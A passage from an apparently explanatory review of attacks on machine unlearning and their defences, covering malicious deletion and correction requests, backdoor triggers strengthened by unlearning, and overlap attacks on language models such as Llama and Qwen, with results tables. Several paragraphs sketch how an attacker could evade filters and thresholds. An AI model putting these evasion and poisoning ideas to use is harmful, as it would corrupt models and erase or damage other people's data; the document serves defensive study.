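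Suppose three honest images lie at distances 4, 6 and 8 from their originals, and three malicious ones at 2, 3 and 5. The malicious image is farther from its original in only one of the nine pairs of an honest and a malicious image, which gives an AUROC of about 0.11. Rejecting images with distances above 5.5 would remove two of the three honest images and none of the malicious ones.

When the attacker could change the images without limit, most of the checks had an AUROC above 0.7. Even at 0.7, the honest image looks more suspicious than the malicious one in three pairs out of ten. When the attacker limited the total change to the pixels, the attack did slightly less damage, but the AUROC often fell well below 0.5. LPIPS, which had been highly effective against the unlimited attack, became the weakest check against the limited one.

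The scores fall below 0.5 because compression can change an image more than the attack does. If compression shifted each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 pixel values by five brightness levels, the distance between the copy and the original would be about 277. If an attacker shifted each value by two levels, the distance would be about 111.

Rejecting images that are suspiciously close instead would not solve the problem, because it would also reject honest users who still have the original file, and the attacker could allow larger changes. Since the attacker can choose any distance in the honest range, distance alone can't separate attackers from honest users. The test may also have made the checks look more effective than they are, because the attacker limited the pixel changes without optimising against any particular hash.

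An exact match is much harder to evade. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so an altered record has no match. Jasiorski and colleagues mention hash-checking as a safeguard against requests for records that were never in the training set. At 32 bytes per image, the hashes for CIFAR-10 would take 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 154 megabytes for the uncompressed images. Even an attacker who knows about this check has to use genuine records.

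An exact check would refuse some honest users. If a developer copied someone's photograph from a website, that person's file may differ from the one in the training set, and the developer may have resized the image before training. A provider could tolerate specific differences, such as capitalization and spacing in text, but an attacker may also use any difference it tolerates.

### Unlearning the stored copy

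This conflict arises because the submitted record both identifies what to delete and supplies the data for the update. Huang and colleagues propose using the record only to identify what to delete. The provider searches its stored training images for the closest match to each submitted image and unlearns the match.

The search can then accept fairly loose matches, because the submitted pixels aren't used to compute the gradient. This defence blocks Huang and colleagues' main attack. It also blocks the attack in which Hu and colleagues push photographs towards the decision boundary, since that attack relies on the service unlearning the uploaded version. But the company in Hu and colleagues' scenario holds no training data, so it would have to ask the developer to search. A provider that has deleted its training data to comply with privacy rules can't use this defence.

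An attacker could exploit the search by altering an image until its closest match is someone else's photograph, causing that person's data to be deleted. The provider could prevent this by searching only the records that the requester contributed, but it would need to know who contributed each record.

The stored copy does nothing against an attacker who chooses harmful combinations of genuine records, or who planted records before training. A provider would have to catch planted records earlier, because by the time of the request they are real training data. Arazzi and colleagues tested three backdoor defences against their attack, in which deleting clean images strengthens a hidden trigger:

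- Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model assign images to one particular class.
- Cognitive Distillation reduces each image to the part that determines the model's prediction, which helps to expose contaminated images.
- I-BAU searches for changes to which the model is unusually sensitive and trains the model to stop relying on them.

On CIFAR-10 with Fisher unlearning, the trigger worked 92.7% of the time without a defence, 87.7% with Neural Cleanse and 88.6% with Cognitive Distillation. Neural Cleanse never identified the right class. Arazzi and colleagues explain that it is designed for triggers that belong to a single class, while their attacker spreads the trigger over several. I-BAU lowered the rate further, to 59.4%, which is still about twice the rate before the deletion.

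### Requests that consist only of a name

For language models, the provider can go further and accept no records from the requester. MAGE, which Li and colleagues propose in *From Anchors to Supervision*, takes only a name.

MAGE queries the model about the person ten times and keeps the names and events that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. It then queries the model about how each name or event is connected to the person to build a network of associations. It uses the stronger links to generate questions whose answer is the person's name, and the provider makes the model unlearn the answers.

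This removes every attack that depends on the wording of the forget set, including appended tokens and Ren and colleagues' use of common words. It also prevents a requester from hiding other people's data in the request. The main drawback is the amount of computation. MAGE needed an average of about 88 rounds of questions per famous person, or up to roughly 880 queries. It needed only about 14 rounds for invented authors, whom the model knew much less about.

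For famous people, MAGE's forget set made the model forget more than either of two sets built from Wikipedia, with three of the four unlearning methods tested. With gradient ascent, the model's score on tests of what it knew about these people fell from 0.678 to 0.537 with MAGE's set, and to 0.596 and 0.570 with the Wikipedia sets. For invented authors, the benchmark's own forget set made the model forget more, lowering the probability of the correct answers under gradient ascent from 0.995 to 0.035, compared with 0.149 for MAGE's set. But MAGE's set preserved more of the model's other abilities. The utility score fell from 0.628 to 0.516 with MAGE's set and to 0.331 with the benchmark's. MAGE also misses some personal details. In one comparison, it recovered an author's birthplace, awards and books, but not the author's gender or the parents' jobs.

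A model may invent facts about a person, so Li and colleagues tested forget sets with different shares of true statements, from none to all. They found that the share made little difference, and suggest that matching what the model has memorised matters more than accuracy. The question format may also explain this result, because every answer is the person's name and the update acts only on the answer. A question based on a false statement would then train the model to avoid the name almost as well as one based on a true statement.

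The name-only system does not rule out the attack that Li and colleagues describe in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, because that attacker submits only permitted names. MAGE's second set of questions protects only entities that the model associates with the requested person, so it would probably miss an entity that overlaps with that person for no obvious reason. The MAGE experiments did not include an attacker.

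### Undoing suspicious corrections

Comparing a request with stored data also helps little with corrections, because the new version is supposed to differ from the old one. Qian and colleagues therefore examine how a corrected record affects the model. Corrected images that imitate the gradient of a mislabelled bird image may have unusual gradients for their own class.

The owner first carries out the corrections, which gives new parameters $\theta_u$, and computes the gradient of the loss on every image. For each class, the owner then looks for a set $Q$ of medoids, real images that represent the others. The best set of a given size minimises the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid:

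$$\min_Q \sum_j \min_{i\in Q} \lVert \nabla \ell(z_i,\theta_u) - \nabla \ell(z_j,\theta_u)\rVert$$

If the gradients of four images were the single numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best two medoids would be 2, which represents three images, and 10, which represents only itself. The owner treats such isolated medoids as suspicious and unlearns them. Finding the best set is impractical for large classes, so Qian and colleagues add medoids one at a time, swap them as long as this improves the set, and estimate the distances from random samples.

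The table shows the attack success rate and test accuracy with and without this filter. The SISA models classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the others classified images of dogs and fish.

| Unlearning method | Images replaced | Success, no filter (%) | Success, filter (%) | Accuracy, no filter (%) | Accuracy, filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4% | 52.5 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 74.2 |
| SISA | 10% | 97.5 | 2.5 | 61.2 | 71.1 |
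| First-order | 4% | 65.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 82.7 |
| First-order | 10% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 62.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Unrolling SGD | 10% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 82.6 |

The filter stopped nearly every attack. Each success rate is based on about 40 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 7% where the measured rate is 0%. That would still be a large improvement.

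Qian and colleagues write that the filter retains test accuracy and even improves it slightly, which is true for SISA and for the larger attacks on the approximate methods. But when the attack replaced 4% or 6% of the images, the filter lowered accuracy under both approximate methods by five to six points. With the filter, these models scored about 80% to 83% at every attack size. The filter itself therefore seems to lower accuracy by a fairly fixed amount, which is visible only when the attack has left overall accuracy mostly intact.

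The most important missing figure is the accuracy after filtering a batch of honest corrections, because an owner doesn't know in advance whether a correction is malicious. An unusual but genuine image can also produce an unusual gradient, so the filter might discard such records, which could leave the model worse at handling rare cases. The owner would then have removed a record that an honest person had only asked to correct.

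The attacker in these tests didn't know about the filter. One who did might spread the attack over more images, so that each has a less unusual gradient. The attacker could also make the malicious images similar enough to form their own group, whose medoid would represent many images and so wouldn't look isolated. Either change might weaken the attack, but it would take a test to find out by how much.

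The filter doesn't apply directly to harmful deletions because it searches the training data left after the request, and a deletion adds nothing to that data.

### Healing with substitute records

A provider that tests the updated model and finds it badly damaged can restore the previous parameters, but it still has to carry out the deletion request. Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing the updated model instead, with a method they call healing. The provider holds some data out of the original training. When someone asks it to delete a record, it unlearns that record, finds a similar one in the held-out data, and briefly trains the model on this substitute.

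The owner can hold back a random set of spare records or pair important training records in advance with a similar "twin". Similarity can be measured by pixel values or by the features the network extracts. If no spare record is similar enough, the owner uses none.

Jasiorski and colleagues held back 30% of the training data and had the model forget 25 images of one class, using Fisher or influence unlearning. They then trained the damaged model for one pass through the data or for about half as many passes as the original training. They tried up to four ways of choosing twins, and also trained on the remaining data with no twins. The table gives the best test accuracy in each case and the data that produced it. AFHQ is a set of animal faces.

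| Data and unlearning method | Before repair (%) | One pass (%) | Longer repair (%) | Retrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Fisher | 84.4 | 98.7, no twins | 99.0, twins | 98.9 |
| Digits, influence | 90.2 | 99.0, twins | 99.0, twins | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 66.8 | 90.1, twins | 91.4, twins | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 80.3 | 91.0, twins | 91.2, no twins | 91.0 |
| AFHQ, Fisher | 96.9 | 99.5, no twins | 99.7, twins | 99.4 |
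| AFHQ, influence | 91.7 | 99.7, twins | 99.7, no twins | 99.4 |

The extra training clearly repaired the models, but the twins may have contributed little. A version with twins gave the best result in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but each comparison included three or four such versions and only one without twins. If all the versions were equally good, one with twins would win about nine of the 12 comparisons by chance. Adding 25 images to tens of thousands could hardly make much difference.

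A harder test supports the same conclusion. When the model had to forget the 25 digits with the worst logits, influence unlearning left it with an accuracy of 11.7%. After one pass, the best twins raised accuracy to 74.7% and randomly chosen substitutes raised it to 65.7%. After five passes, the random substitutes reached 92.7% and the best twins 87.7%, both still well below the 98.7% that retraining gave.

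The longer repair still took between half and two thirds as many passes as full retraining. Holding back data also lowers accuracy, though it is unclear by how much. The CIFAR-10 model trained on 70% of the data started at 91.5% accuracy, while a model trained on all of it scored 95.3% in a separate test. The two scores may not be comparable, and elsewhere the researchers found that removing a random 30% of the data made almost no difference.

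Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that it is paradoxical to remove a record and then teach the model something very similar. They describe healing as suited to cases where the unlearning is only apparent and serves a formal requirement. Healing need not be a problem if the substitute comes from an unrelated person, since the model's owner could have trained on it from the start. But if the closest substitute is another photograph of the requester, healing partly reverses the deletion.

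The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether healing would correct a single error an attacker had chosen. Healing could fail completely against planted records, because the remaining data would still include the poison. The researchers conclude that healing protects exact unlearning especially well, but they report repairs only after approximate unlearning.

### Restoring entities that nobody asked to remove

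Li and colleagues' repair for overlapping entities, called SAUP, is more specific. Before removing the entities named in a request, the provider measures their overlap with each entity on a protected list, using the same whitened cosine and 0.9 threshold as the attacker. After unlearning, the provider trains the model to recover the protected entities that this check flagged.

Ordinary training would also bring back the requested entities, because they share internal directions with the protected ones. The provider therefore minimises a combined loss:

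$$\lambda_V L_V + \lambda_R L_R - \lambda_U L_U + \lambda_{\text{dec}} L_{\text{dec}}$$

$L_V$ is the loss on questions about the flagged entities, and $L_R$ is the loss on questions about unrelated ones. $L_U$ is the loss for the requested entities, and its minus sign makes the model continue to forget them. The last term, $L_{\text{dec}}$, is large when the vectors for a flagged and a requested entity still point in similar directions, and it moves only the requested entity's vector. The constants $\lambda$ weight the terms.

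The provider also removes part of the recovery gradient. If $g_V$ and $g_U$ are the gradients of $L_V$ and $L_U$, it replaces $g_V$ with

$$g_V - \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_V, g_U\rangle}{\lVert g_U\rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

For example, if $g_V = (3, 4)$ and $g_U = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $g_V$ along $g_U$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The model then recovers the protected entity more slowly, but the recovery step no longer helps it recover the requested one. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the provider leaves $g_V$ unchanged.

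The table shows the scores for answers about both groups when the provider used gradient ascent.

| Model and protected entities | Protected, original | Protected, after request | Protected, repaired | Requested, original | Requested, after request | Requested, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general facts | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
| Llama, medical terms | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.655 |
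| Llama, demographic groups | 0.850 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.382 | 0.460 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.840 | 0.695 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.670 | 0.690 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.848 | 0.828 | 0.718 | 0.703 |
| Qwen, demographic groups | 0.899 | 0.623 | 0.839 | 0.817 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

In nearly every case, the repair restored most of what the model had lost on the protected entities. For general facts on Llama, however, it also raised the score for the requested entities from 0.377 to 0.590, reversing almost half of the removal. With NPO, it reversed slightly more than half. An honest requester would have reason to object to these reversals. On Qwen, the repair brought back little about the requested entities, but the provider had not removed them very thoroughly to begin with.

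Each part of the method seems to help. In a test on demographic groups, training only on the protected entities raised their score to 0.883 but left the score for the requested entities at 0.583. The full method gave 0.800 for the protected entities and 0.367 for the requested ones. Repair can also slightly lower the score for unrelated entities, which fell from 0.650 to 0.587 for demographic groups on Llama with gradient ascent.

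Li and colleagues compared SAUP with a simpler approach, in which the provider questions the updated model about its protected entities and repairs those whose answers have become much worse. With one question per entity, it missed 25% to 35% of the entities the overlap check had flagged. With three questions, it missed 5% to 18%. Some of those entities may not have been damaged, so the misses don't prove that the overlap check is the better detector. The difference in repair is clearer. For demographic groups, the simpler approach restored the protected entities to 0.705 but let the requested ones rise to 0.625, while SAUP restored the protected entities to 0.751 and kept the requested ones at 0.460.

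SAUP protects only what is on the provider's list. In the experiments, the list was the entire dataset from which the attacker had picked the targets, so it always included them. A real provider would have to guess which people, brands or medical terms an attacker might target.

The attacker and the provider also used the same measure of overlap, so the check was certain to flag every target. An attacker who knows the threshold could escape the check by choosing names that score 0.85, but Li and colleagues did not test whether this slightly weaker overlap would still do enough damage.
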